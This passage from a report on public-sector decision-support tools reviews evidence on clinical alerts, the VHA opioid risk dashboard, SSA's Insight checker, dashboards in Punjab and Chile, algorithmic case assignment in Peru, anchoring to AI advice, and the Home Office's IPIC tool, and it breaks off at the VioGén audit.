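Using extra information to filter alerts can avoid this trade-off. If a filter removed half of the false alarms at the lower threshold and none of the correct alerts, the total would fall from 1,140 to 650, and about 25% of those remaining would be correct. Drug allergy warnings are good candidates for filtering because a patient's record may show that they have since taken the drug without a reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses this kind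 of evidence to find false alarms. It warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss correct alerts too.

### An opioid dashboard and a duty to review

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, tested a different way of getting staff to act on a risk. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) covers patients prescribed opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. It predicts each patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event within the next year.

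*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's dashboard, which is updated every night. It shows a patient's risk as a percentage and as a band (low, medium, high or very high). It also lists the patient's relevant diagnoses and prescriptions, the safety measures already in place, and upcoming appointments. The dashboard does not interrupt doctors while they are doing something else.

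In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to review every patient in the "very high" band. A team with expertise in the common risk factors had to review each patient's risk and treatment and decide whether the patient needed more, such as a referral to a pain specialist or a supply of naloxone, which reverses an overdose. Staff recorded the review in a standard note. The band therefore worked like an alert that required a response, although the requirement came from a policy rather than a pop-up.

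The VHA tested the order with a staggered rollout at all 140 of its medical centres. At first, "very high" covered the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, those above 16.56%. The VHA then lowered the threshold to 6.09%, which covered the top 5%. Each centre switched to the lower threshold in either February or August 2019, chosen at random, and the VHA did not tell staff about the change.

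The trial followed 44,042 patients whose risk lay between the two thresholds. The dashboard displayed their risk percentages and risk factors throughout, so the lower threshold changed only their risk band and the duty that came with it. Staff reviewed 29.8% of these patients under the lower threshold and 4.2% under the higher one. Patients under the lower threshold also received an average of 0.5 more safety measures than those under the higher one.

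The odds of death within about four months were 22% lower for patients under the lower threshold (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). This is encouraging but less firm than it looks, because the result depends on the statistical model. The raw death rates were almost equal, at 6.9% under the lower threshold and 6.7% under the higher one, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre and differences between patients. They had to adjust for time because more of the patients under the lower threshold entered late in the trial. They also added deaths to their list of outcomes after the trial had begun.

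Overdoses, falls and other serious events, the study's original outcomes, did not change significantly. Reviews may have brought patients into closer contact with doctors, who then recorded more of these events, which could have hidden a real improvement. Closer contact is less likely to affect the number of recorded deaths, because deaths are harder to miss.

The trial suggests that requiring a review can achieve something that showing a percentage on a dashboard does not, because staff rarely reviewed these patients when they could see the risk but didn't have to act. Every centre had the dashboard, so the trial doesn't show that the display was unnecessary. The additional reviews also can't easily account for the whole effect. A 22% fall in the odds of death means about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. To cause that fall alone, the additional reviews would have had to prevent about four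 in five deaths among the patients who received them, which is implausible. At the weak end of the confidence interval, they would have had to prevent about one in five. The true effect may therefore be smaller than the main estimate, or the "very high" label may also have changed the care of patients who had no recorded review.

The effects were very different for two groups of patients. In *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) studied 10,685 trial participants who had taken opioids for a long time. Requiring a case review reduced the share who stopped taking opioids by about 11 percentage points and the share who died by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). More patients might have been expected to stop, because a doctor who sees a "very high" label may be tempted to end the prescription, and stopping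 suddenly can be dangerous for these patients.

But among 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder, the lower threshold was associated with 74% higher odds of death within 90 days (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). The increase was largest among those who had a prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, though that estimate is very imprecise. The physician Darius Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced the drugs too quickly, and that newly diagnosed patients may have had too little support. Both findings come from later analyses of parts of the trial and need confirmation. If they are right, the duty protected patients when it led to steadier treatment but endangered them when it led doctors to withdraw a drug.

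Lowering the threshold also increased the work. *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) reports that in mid-2018, when the duty to review covered only the top 1% of patients, half of the medical centres in a survey had completed at least 71% of their reviews. A typical centre had 18 to do. Extending the duty to the top 5% strained staff at many centres, and under 30% of the added patients had a recorded review. The two figures come from different measurements, but one would expect the completion rate to fall when the list grows about fivefold and the staff does not.

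The VHA had also warned a randomly chosen half of the centres that they would face extra oversight and support if they completed less than 97% of their reviews. The warning made no difference to completion. Rogal and colleagues found higher completion at centres that monitored their own progress and adjusted how they worked. Those centres may simply have been better run, so the link doesn't prove that monitoring helped.

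### Insight, a checker for disability decisions

Alerts can also draw attention to possible mistakes in officials' work. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses software called Insight to check written decisions on disability benefit claims. A claimant whom the agency has turned down can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal to the Appeals Council, which may send the case back for another look.

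*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight, a tool that extracts the findings and reasons from the text of a decision, combines them with the agency's records and runs about 30 checks for contradictions and breaches of policy. For example, if a decision relies on a rule for claimants of a certain age, Insight can compare that rule with the claimant's date of birth.

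Staff who write decisions for the judges run Insight on their drafts, and analysts at the appeals level run it on decisions that judges have issued. The alerts appear after a click, so they don't interrupt anyone. They contain no advice on how to resolve a problem or whether the claimant should get benefits, and staff see a reminder on the screen that a flag is only a starting point. Readers can check most flags by looking at the sentence and the rule in question.

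The best figures on decision quality are in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. It describes an internal study of about 50,000 appeals-level cases during the first five months in which all analysts could use the software.

| | Cases where analysts used Insight | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
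| Errors that analysts recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that appeals judges or officers returned for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases also took 4.7 fewer days on average when analysts used Insight. But analysts chose whether to use it, and used it 55% to 60% of the time. If more careful analysts used it more, or if analysts used it more on straightforward cases, some of the difference would have existed without the software. Randomly assigning which cases were analyzed with Insight would have shown how much of the difference the software caused.

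In the auditors' survey, 203 of 274 users (74%) found the flags useful. However, 71 people wrote that flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, and 49 wrote that flags were not material to the review, which can happen when a flag correctly identifies a slip that doesn't affect the outcome.

Insight's effect on speed depended on the user's job. At the appeals level, 75 users said it made their work faster and 15 said it made their work slower. Among hearing-level users, 7 said faster and 16 said slower. One respondent explained that most of the feedback arrives once a draft is complete, so the writer has to rewrite part of it.

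SSA had hoped that better drafts would mean fewer cases sent back by the Appeals Council, but the auditors could not tell whether this had happened because the agency had not tracked it. The agency had also made such a reduction hard to achieve. At the time of the audit, Insight was mandatory only for fully favourable decisions, which claimants have little reason to appeal. The agency itself had reviewed just 1.6% of favourable decisions before payment in 2014 and 2015, so errors in the rest would rarely have led to a case being sent back, with or without Insight.

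The agency planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable decisions. In its list of AI systems, the Social Security Administration (2024) says that Insight gives real-time alerts to staff at both levels. Glaze and colleagues report that internal studies link Insight to better and faster work, but say that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

A second internal study of two of the flags found that each was right more than 86% of the time. That is far better than the 14% in the false-alarm example, but it doesn't measure how many errors Insight misses. One user told the auditors about a decision with several legal errors, none of which Insight flagged. To learn how often this happens, the agency would have to check a random sample of the decisions Insight didn't flag.

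## What do dashboards change in how managers supervise staff and share out work?

A risk score or an alert usually concerns one case. A dashboard shows many sites, teams or members of staff on one page, so a manager can compare them and decide which to visit, whom to question and how to share out work. Some dashboards make forecasts, like the staffing forecast ward managers in Augsburg tried, but most report what has already happened. The main field trials tested dashboards that showed counts and averages, not predictions. These trials are still useful evidence about decision support tools, because a manager faces much the same choice about a clinic marked in red whether the marking is based on a count or a model.

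### Three offices on one page

Suppose a manager oversees three benefit offices. A dashboard shows each office's clearance rate, the number of claims it closed divided by the number it received.

| Office | Claims received | Claims closed | Clearance rate | Rate the month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 90 | 90% | 96% |
| East | 120 | 102 | 85% | 85% |
| South | 240 | 180 | 75% | 66% |

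If the designer sorts the list by clearance rate and colours anything below 80% red, South comes last and is the only office in red. Sorting by change since the previous month puts North last instead, because its rate fell by 6 points while South's rose by 9. South's team leader may be doing the best work of the three, but South also added 60 claims to its backlog, more than the other two offices combined, so it may still need the most help.

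These figures don't measure how hard the claims were or whether staff decided them correctly. Who sees them also matters, because a red mark may lead to a phone call if only the manager sees it but to a public reprimand if a minister does.

### Red clinics in Punjab

In Punjab, a Pakistani province of about 100 million people, government inspectors are supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month. They used to record their visits on paper, and senior officials learned little from the forms. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020), in *Data and Policy Decisions*, tested a phone app that sent each report straight to an online dashboard. The app recorded the time and place of the visit, and inspectors had to photograph every staff member they marked present. The health department introduced the app in 18 of 35 districts, which the researchers chose at random.

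The app led inspectors to visit more clinics, at least for a while. In June 2012, 52% of clinics in the app districts had received an inspection in the previous month, compared with 26% elsewhere. By October the figures were 34% and 24%, and the difference was no longer clearly significant. There was no clear evidence that the extra inspections improved staff attendance in general.

The researchers also built a test into the dashboard, which showed each district's senior health official a list of inspection reports. A report turned red if at least three of the clinic's staff (usually seven people) were absent. Nobody outside the research team knew the rule. A clinic with three staff absent is probably not very different from one with two absent, so if they later differ, the colour is the likely cause.

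Surveyors making unannounced visits found a doctor at 23.6% of the clinics that had narrowly avoided a red mark, compared with an estimated 41.3% of those that had narrowly received one, an increase of 17.7 percentage points, or 75%. Other staff attended no more often than before. Senior officials said they looked at the dashboard about once a week, and the effect appeared about 10 to 20 days after a report. Callen and colleagues think the officials gave a verbal warning to the doctors, who run the clinics.

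The 75% figure comes from only 130 reports on 112 clinics. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 34 percentage points, and the effect was not significant when the researchers included clinics further from the line. The two groups also differed on 4 of 18 background characteristics, although adjusting for these changed the result little. The trial provides good evidence that a colour can prompt a manager to act, but its evidence on how much that achieves is weak.

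Managers also need the power to act on what a dashboard shows. The red mark raised doctors' attendance by about 36 percentage points in the third of constituencies with the closest elections, but had no apparent effect in the least competitive third. In interviews, 44% of senior health officials said a politician had interfered in the past year when they tried to discipline an employee. Callen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between constituencies is speculative, but it fits what the officials told them.

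### Six years of red marks for schools

Punjab's schools had a similar but much larger system, which Saad Gulzar, one of the researchers on the clinic trial, also helped evaluate. From December 2011 to May 2018, monitoring staff visited each of the province's 52,000 public schools every month of the school year, unannounced and on a random day. They recorded whether teachers and pupils were present and whether facilities such as toilets worked. Later, they tested some pupils as well.

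An earlier version of *Command and Can't Control* by Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues (2023) describes how managers used the results. The lowest-ranking education officials each looked after about 20 schools. A monthly report gave the average for each group of schools and coloured it red, orange or green according to fixed thresholds. Senior managers met monthly to discuss the reports, and the chief minister, who heads the provincial government, chaired a quarterly meeting. One district official recalled that "the red were reprimanded and the greens were appreciated."

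Small accidents, such as a teacher falling ill, can decide whether a group of schools falls above or below a threshold in a given month. So over a year, some officials get more red marks than others by chance. In the current version of *Command and Can't Control*, Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues (2025) used this chance variation to estimate the effect of extra red marks.

Red marks had almost no measured effect on school performance. More than doubling their average number raised teachers' attendance by about a tenth of a percentage point. The effects on pupils' attendance, facilities and test scores were all below one point, and the large amount of data made these estimates precise. Officials did not visit the affected schools more often or replace their head teachers. Areas with more red marks for attendance received 15% to 18% more government funding, but this was only about $60 per school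 per year, and there was no sign that schools spent more on their operations as a result.

### Why the red marks seemed to work

The scheme lasted more than six years and won international praise. Reversion to the mean may be part of the reason, since unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A simple calculation shows that this effect can be strong.

Suppose every clinic in a district has seven staff, each of whom is absent one day in five, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are absent on the day of an inspection, which turns the clinic red on the dashboard, is about 15%. With monthly inspections, about 85% of the clinics will turn red at least once in a year, even though all are equally good. About 85% of the clinics that turn red will be clear at the next inspection, whatever the manager does. A manager who reprimands every red clinic will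 see most of them improve and may conclude that reprimands work.

Something similar happened in Punjab's schools, where 82% of the groups turned red at least once. After the same dip, schools in red groups recovered much like similar schools in groups that weren't marked red. According to an estimate in the 2023 version, analysts could have discovered this within months of launch, but the province had no team with the skills to make the comparison.

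A dashboard could make the mistake less likely by showing twelve months of results beside each site, which would help a manager distinguish a clinic that had one bad day from one that is short of staff every month. It could also show how often sites that narrowly avoided a red mark recover without any attention.

### Why clinics responded and schools did not

The two studies used similar methods in the same province but got different results. One possible explanation is that the clinics had more room to improve. Doctors were present at fewer than a quarter of the clinics that narrowly avoided a red mark, while teacher attendance averaged 93% in school groups without a red mark and 80% even in those with one.

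A red mark on a clinic also pointed to one doctor in charge, whom a senior official could call, while a red mark on a group of schools covered around 20 head teachers. The reports suggested which schools to focus on, but the official still had to find the cause. Novelty may also have helped in the clinics, since the trial covered the first year of a new system. The clinic result came from a small sample and may have been partly luck. Gulzar and colleagues suggest that pilots like the one in the clinics may not be a sustainable way to manage public services on a large scale.

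Both studies compare sites with and without a red mark within a system that monitored all of them. If the monitoring had made every school official work harder, the comparison would not detect it. Gulzar and colleagues think it more plausible that officials did not respond to the punishments.

### Simpler figures for court managers in Chile

A trial in Chile's family courts tested whether managers would do better if they could read their own figures more easily. Each court has a manager who plans its schedule and supervises 40 to 60 staff, while judges decide the cases. Since 2018, managers have had an online platform called Quantum, which contains detailed statistics about every court.

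*Information Frictions and Court Performance* (Carrillo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median manager logged in to the dashboard six times in the first 14 months, and that more than a third never logged in. In a survey, 31% of family court managers misstated their own court's recent clearance rate by more than 25%.

The trial covered 49 family courts in the first half of 2021. Some managers kept the old homepage, a dense table. Others got a simplified page with a few important figures, including percentages and rates. A third group got the simplified page with a pop-up window that showed their court's best measure and two worst, and compared the court with a similar one. The researchers also sent about half of the managers, chosen at random, emails encouraging them to use the platform.

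The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks an effect that is significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Simplified page | Simplified page and pop-up | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed as a share of new cases | +0.36* | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Hearings scheduled within 70 days | +0.25* | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Written requests answered within three working days | +0.10* | +0.10* | +0.05 |
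| Share of open cases less than two years old | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.08* |
| Hearings held on the original date | −0.26* | −0.38* | −0.37* |

The simplified page had the best results overall. The paper's abstract reports that it raised the clearance rate by about one standard deviation, but the main estimate is 0.36 standard deviations. This was the only gain that remained significant after Carrillo and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes, which may reflect the small sample of 49 courts.

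Managers with the simplified page did not log in significantly more often, so the improvement probably came from what they understood when they used it. This suggests that agencies that already have the data can gain something by removing figures from the first page instead of adding new ones.

The pop-up did not help and may have done some harm. Courts that had it were significantly slower to schedule hearings than courts with the simplified page alone. Carrillo and colleagues think the pop-up drew managers' attention to the three measures it named, which could change from month to month. When the judiciary later rebuilt the platform, it kept many features of the simplified page but left out the pop-up.

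### Who should get which case?

Managers also use lists and dashboards to share out work. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested whether software could do this better at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The agency's legal analysts prepare cases against companies that may have broken environmental rules. After notifying a company of the charges, the agency normally has nine months to finish the case, with one possible extension of three months. If it misses the deadline, it must drop the case.

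Team leaders had always decided which analyst got which case. The agency worried that they shared out work unevenly and overlooked cases that were about to expire, so it built an algorithm to replace them. The algorithm worked in four steps:

1. It divided the cases in each economic sector among that sector's analysts at random and as evenly as possible, and put those closest to their legal deadline first.
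2. It selected the most valuable set of cases that would fit into each analyst's available time, based on how long a case of that complexity should take.
3. It gave each stage of each case a suggested completion date.
4. It repeated the process 100 times, and the agency used the version that promised the most completed cases by the end of 2023.

The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The researchers randomly assigned 56 analysts to receive the algorithm's lists and 39 to receive cases from their managers. They also randomised which cases displayed the suggested dates, so they could separate the effect of the dates from that of the lists.

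Analysts finished about 40% of the cases by the end of the year. They finished 44% of those assigned by managers and 38% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced on-time completion by 5 percentage points, while showing a suggested date raised it by about 4. Neither change had a detectable effect on fines or on how often companies appealed.

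Both estimates are significant only at the looser 10% level, and only with the adjustments. The dates helped mainly in cases that managers had assigned. When the researchers compared cases handled by the same analyst, a date raised on-time completion by about 5 points on managers' lists and by less than 1 point on the algorithm's, but the difference between these effects was not significant.

### What the managers knew

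The algorithm had data on the complexity of each case but did not account for which analysts were good at complex ones. Managers knew this from working with their teams. When they shared out the work, an experienced analyst was about 15 percentage points more likely than a less experienced one to get a complex case, other things being equal. On the algorithm's lists, the difference was only 3 points and not statistically significant.

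The algorithm made almost no difference to on-time completion in simple cases, but its disadvantage was about 9 points greater in complex ones. With slightly different controls, this gap was smaller and not significant. Matching hard cases to experienced staff is therefore a plausible explanation for the disadvantage, but the experiment does not prove it.

The results also suggest that even workloads may not be a sign of good management. The algorithm did no better in teams where caseloads had been uneven, although it was partly meant to equalise them. Teams with more uneven caseloads finished more cases on time. This is only a correlation, but a dashboard that coloured uneven caseloads red might lead a good manager to undo a sensible arrangement.

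The experiment compared managers who had full control with managers who had none. It did not test software that proposes a list the manager can change, which many agencies would prefer. It also did not test an algorithm that accounted for analysts' experience, which might have avoided part of the loss.

The circumstances may have favoured the managers. Because the algorithm was handling the other analysts, the managers had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to and could give each decision more thought. The agency had also just hired dozens of temporary analysts, which made differences in experience unusually large. In a stable team whose members all do similar work, a manager's knowledge of who is good at what would probably help less.

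### When the list is longer than the day

A team leader can use a ranked worklist to decide which cases to take first, but the number of staff determines how many cases the team can take. Suppose a housing department ranks 500 tenants by their risk of losing their home and has enough staff to support 80 of them. The tenant in 80th place gets a caseworker and the tenant in 81st place does not, although their risks are 12.1% and 12.0%. If two caseworkers leave, some tenants who would have qualified last month will miss out, even though their risk is the same.

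The scores are rarely accurate enough to justify such a sharp difference. Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, as the two university admissions models did. For someone near 80th place on a list, the choice of model could decide whether they get help.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare what happens under two rules as resources shrink. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the highest category before moving to the next, while under fixed shares it reserves part of its budget for each category.

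Suppose 50 of the 500 tenants are at high risk, 150 at medium risk and 300 at low risk, and the fixed shares are 50%, 30% and 20% respectively. The table shows each tenant's chance of support.

| Risk category | 80 places, strict ranking | 80 places, fixed shares | 40 places, strict ranking | 40 places, fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Medium | 20% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
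| Low | 0% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

With 80 places, a high-risk tenant is five times as likely to get support as a medium-risk tenant under either rule. When the budget halves, the ratio stays at five under fixed shares, but under strict ranking medium-risk tenants have no chance of getting support. Moon and Guha show that, under strict ranking, relative gaps between social groups can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. This can happen even if the agency treats everyone within a category alike, because some groups have more members in the lower categories.

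Fixed shares have a serious drawback, because with 40 places they leave 30 high-risk tenants without support, compared with 10 under strict ranking. Strict ranking does more good if the tenants with the highest scores are also the ones support would help most. The argument for fixed shares is stronger when the scores are imprecise, or when they measure risk but not who would benefit.

A designer can make the cut-off less rigid and still keep the ranking. The worklist could mark the point where capacity is expected to run out and show tenants with nearly equal scores as tied, so that a team leader uses other information to choose between them. The department could also give a few places to randomly chosen tenants further down the list, which would help it find out whether the ranking works, as the control group does in DWP's advances model.

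### Gaming and neglected work

Gaming a measure means improving the figure without improving what it stands for. A court manager could raise the clearance rate by having staff close easy cases first, and a clinic could report absent staff as present. Direct evidence on how often gaming happens with dashboards like these is limited, partly because the systems in Punjab made gaming difficult.

The clinic app required photographs and recorded locations, and the rule for red marks was secret. In the schools, the data collectors did not report to the officials whose areas they measured, and their figures closely matched a separate annual census. Gulzar and colleagues also checked for a suspicious number of results just on the safe side of the thresholds, which would suggest that someone was adjusting figures to avoid a red mark. They found none. Any agency with a threshold on its dashboard can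 run the same check.

Keeping the rule secret is harder to defend outside an experiment. It stops staff from gaming the rule, but it also stops them from knowing what their managers expect or challenging a red mark they think is unfair. Independent data collection avoids this problem but costs more.

Honest staff can also concentrate on what the dashboard measures and neglect other work. Health inspectors in Punjab reported spending about 24 more minutes inspecting clinics after the app arrived and about 14 fewer inspecting hospitals, which the app did not cover. The fall in hospital time was not statistically significant, and the survey covered only 117 inspectors, so this evidence is only suggestive. In Peru, some of the benefit of suggested dates may have come from analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones on the same list.

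In Chile, all three changes reduced the share of hearings held on their original date, even though the dashboard showed that measure. Carrillo and colleagues think managers scheduled more hearings to get through cases faster, and courts then had to postpone some of them. This trade-off may have been good for the court but bad for people such as a parent who had taken a day off work for a custody hearing. The researchers found no sign in how cases ended that faster work led to worse outcomes, but they could not get data on appeals.

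DWP's figures on its case reviews could create similar pressures. Agents have a reason to rush if their manager watches only the number of reviews completed per day, and to look hard for trivial mistakes if the manager watches only the share of reviews that uncover an error. Neither figure shows how many claimants with correct claims had their payments stopped.

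## Does it matter when the advice appears and how much work it takes to reject it?

Both a manager's dashboard and the screen on which a caseworker decides can create pressure to agree with a tool. The same recommendation, in the same words, can lead to different decisions depending on whether it appears as soon as the file opens or only after the caseworker has recorded a view, and on whether rejecting it takes a click or a written explanation.

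### Advice before, after or on request

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even when it is irrelevant. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

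A risk score is more informative than a random number, so moving towards it is often sensible. But when caseworkers see the score before making their own judgment, the agency loses an independent opinion. Suppose a caseworker and a tool are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. If the caseworker just copies the tool, they always agree and are right 80% of the time. A supervisor who sees two matching answers can't tell whether the caseworker judged the case independently or copied the tool.

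Asking for the caseworker's view first also lets an agency measure how much the advice changed it. If a caseworker puts a risk at 10%, sees the tool's 40% and settles on 25%, the estimate has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the tool's, so the advice had a weight of one half. If the caseworker had seen the 40% before forming a view, the agency could not tell how much it influenced the final 25%.

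A third option is to show the advice only when officials ask for it. This leaves more to their judgment, but they may ask mainly about puzzling cases, which makes the tool's effect harder to evaluate, as in Haim and Vaithianathan's study.

### What happens when people have to think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that they call cognitive forcing, because each one interrupts the habit of glancing at the advice and accepting it. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates. Some saw an AI system's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make a choice first and could then revise it, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

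Participants with the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw suggestions and explanations straight away. They also disliked the designs, and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so an agency that adopted such a screen might get the least improvement from the staff who most needed it. However, participants were choosing ingredients for someone else's dinner, so the findings may not apply to decisions such as whether to investigate a family.

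A later study, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found that people who had longer to decide were less anchored to an AI system's wrong predictions. Since people can't spend extra time on every case, the study also tested giving them more time when the system was less confident. Combined with an explanation, this helped people depart from predictions that were both uncertain and wrong. For a caseworker with forty cases, a compulsory 30-second wait on each would add 20 minutes, while a wait on only the ten least certain would add five.

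Deciding before seeing the advice looks less attractive in an experiment with professionals. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for signs of disease in animals' X-rays. Some saw an AI system's findings from the start, while others recorded provisional answers before seeing them.

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have anchored them to their own first impression. They also rated the AI as less useful. Surprisingly, recording an answer first did not make them slower, so the extra step may take less time than managers fear.

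The two experiments are compatible, because forcing can reduce over-reliance, as Buçinca and colleagues show, and also increase under-reliance, as the radiologists' results show. Which effect matters more depends on how often the tool is right and how good the staff are without it. If the tool is usually right when its advice differs from their judgment, making staff commit to an answer before they see the advice will tend to preserve their mistakes.

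Field evidence points in the same direction but is much weaker. In Douglas County, teams opened the score late and it rarely changed their minds. The Colorado hospital trial found a benefit when teams looked the family up near the start of the discussion. The two trials differed in other ways too, and nobody has randomised when a child protection team sees its score.

A team leader, unlike a lone caseworker, can split the work between two officials. One prepares the case without seeing the score, and the other sees both the score and the first official's proposal. This preserves an independent opinion without requiring anyone to abandon a view they have just committed to. However, it takes two people's time, and the second official may still defer to the score.

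### The Home Office's immigration tool, click by click

A tool used by the UK Home Office, the government department responsible for immigration, illustrates the work needed to accept or reject advice. The tool, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), suggests what immigration enforcement staff should do next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained redacted manuals and other documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests.

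IPIC follows "business rules" that staff write, and does not learn from data. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and returns a recommended next action. *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on a request for more details of the tool, quotes the Home Office's description. Each rule applies to the widest possible pool of records, and managers then narrow the results to suit their priorities.

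According to the manuals, a manager filters the recommendations, allocates them to groups of staff and sets the order in which a "Get next" button serves them. A caseworker who presses the button receives the case at the front of the queue. The manager can also see how many recommendations staff have accepted and rejected.

The caseworker's two choices then take different amounts of work:

| | Accept | Reject |
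|---|---|---|
| Steps | Click, then confirm that the records are up to date | Click, tick one or more reasons, then write an explanation |
| How long the case stays visible | 5 days | 20 days |

The difference in effort need not be large to affect a decision. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one are equally bad, and count each as a loss of 10. If rejecting takes no extra work, a caseworker should reject whenever a recommendation is more likely wrong than right. But suppose writing the explanation feels like a loss of 4. If q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, accepting has an average loss of 10q, while rejecting has an average loss of 10(1 − q) + 4. Rejecting has the smaller average loss only when q is above 70%, so a caseworker who is 60% sure that the tool is wrong will still accept its advice.

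The effect shrinks as the stakes grow. If each mistake counts as a loss of 100 and writing the explanation still counts as a loss of 4, the caseworker needs to be only 52% sure that the advice is wrong to reject it. Extra paperwork should therefore matter most when the decision looks minor to the caseworker. Choosing which case to progress next may look minor to the caseworker but not to the people whose cases are involved.

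### Privacy International's criticism and the Home Office's replies

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) argued that IPIC pushes officials towards accepting its recommendations because rejecting them takes more work. It added that officials with heavy targets and backlogs have little reason to examine a recommendation critically. It also criticised the system for giving officials weeks to change a rejection but only days to change an acceptance.

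The Home Office says written explanations can reveal a faulty rule or a mistake in the data. This is a reasonable argument for asking for reasons when a recommendation is rejected. If a rule keeps recommending action against people whose appeals are still open, the pattern will appear in the reasons for rejection. But the same argument supports asking for some reasons on acceptance, since a rule can also be faulty in cases where nobody noticed a problem.

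The department has also said that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones, and that a person reviews every recommendation behind a decision that would affect a migrant. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action. Staff still have to enter it in the main casework system, which gives them another chance to stop. This second step may also explain the shorter period on screen, because an accepted case continues in that other system.

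These replies do not fully answer the criticism. A department with no acceptance target can still expect staff to clear a certain number of cases, which favors the quicker button. A rule that a person must review every case also does not set how long the review takes. The claim that the design changes decisions is plausible but untested. The acceptance counts alone cannot show whether it does, and no published study has compared IPIC's screen with one on which both choices take the same work.

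The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool only suggests which case a caseworker should progress, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention settlement applications, bail conditions and removals. The ICO accepted the department's account and let it withhold the remaining details, on the grounds that they could help people avoid immigration controls. The ICO was ruling on disclosure and did not examine how carefully staff review the recommendations.

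On 18 August 2025 Privacy International formally complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps staff decide whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, reviewers using the second tool can only accept or reject its recommendation, which is usually to keep the tag or switch the person to a device that is not attached to the body. An automatic "harm score" also sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. If that is right, the designer has removed some of the reviewer's options, which influences decisions more strongly than making those options laborious.

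Home Office figures in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* show that staff used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. We can't tell whether the reviews were rushed without knowing how many people did them.

Privacy International asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but a year after the complaint Privacy International had announced no outcome. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), written for the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, still lists IPIC among the Home Office systems on trial or in use.

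In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, Helios, a border watch-listing platform launched in October 2024 (ICO, *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026). Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had no dedicated way to report errors. They were also told to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to tell which record needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them.

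The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. Some travellers were wrongly detained for extra checks. The case is relevant to IPIC because a written explanation improves a tool only if it reaches someone who can correct the rule or record. Otherwise, writing the explanation is wasted work, and caseworkers will probably realise this.

### What a low override rate can prove

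Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more violence. An officer answers questions about the case and the software returns a risk level, from no apparent risk to extreme, which determines how much protection the police provide. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) reports that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

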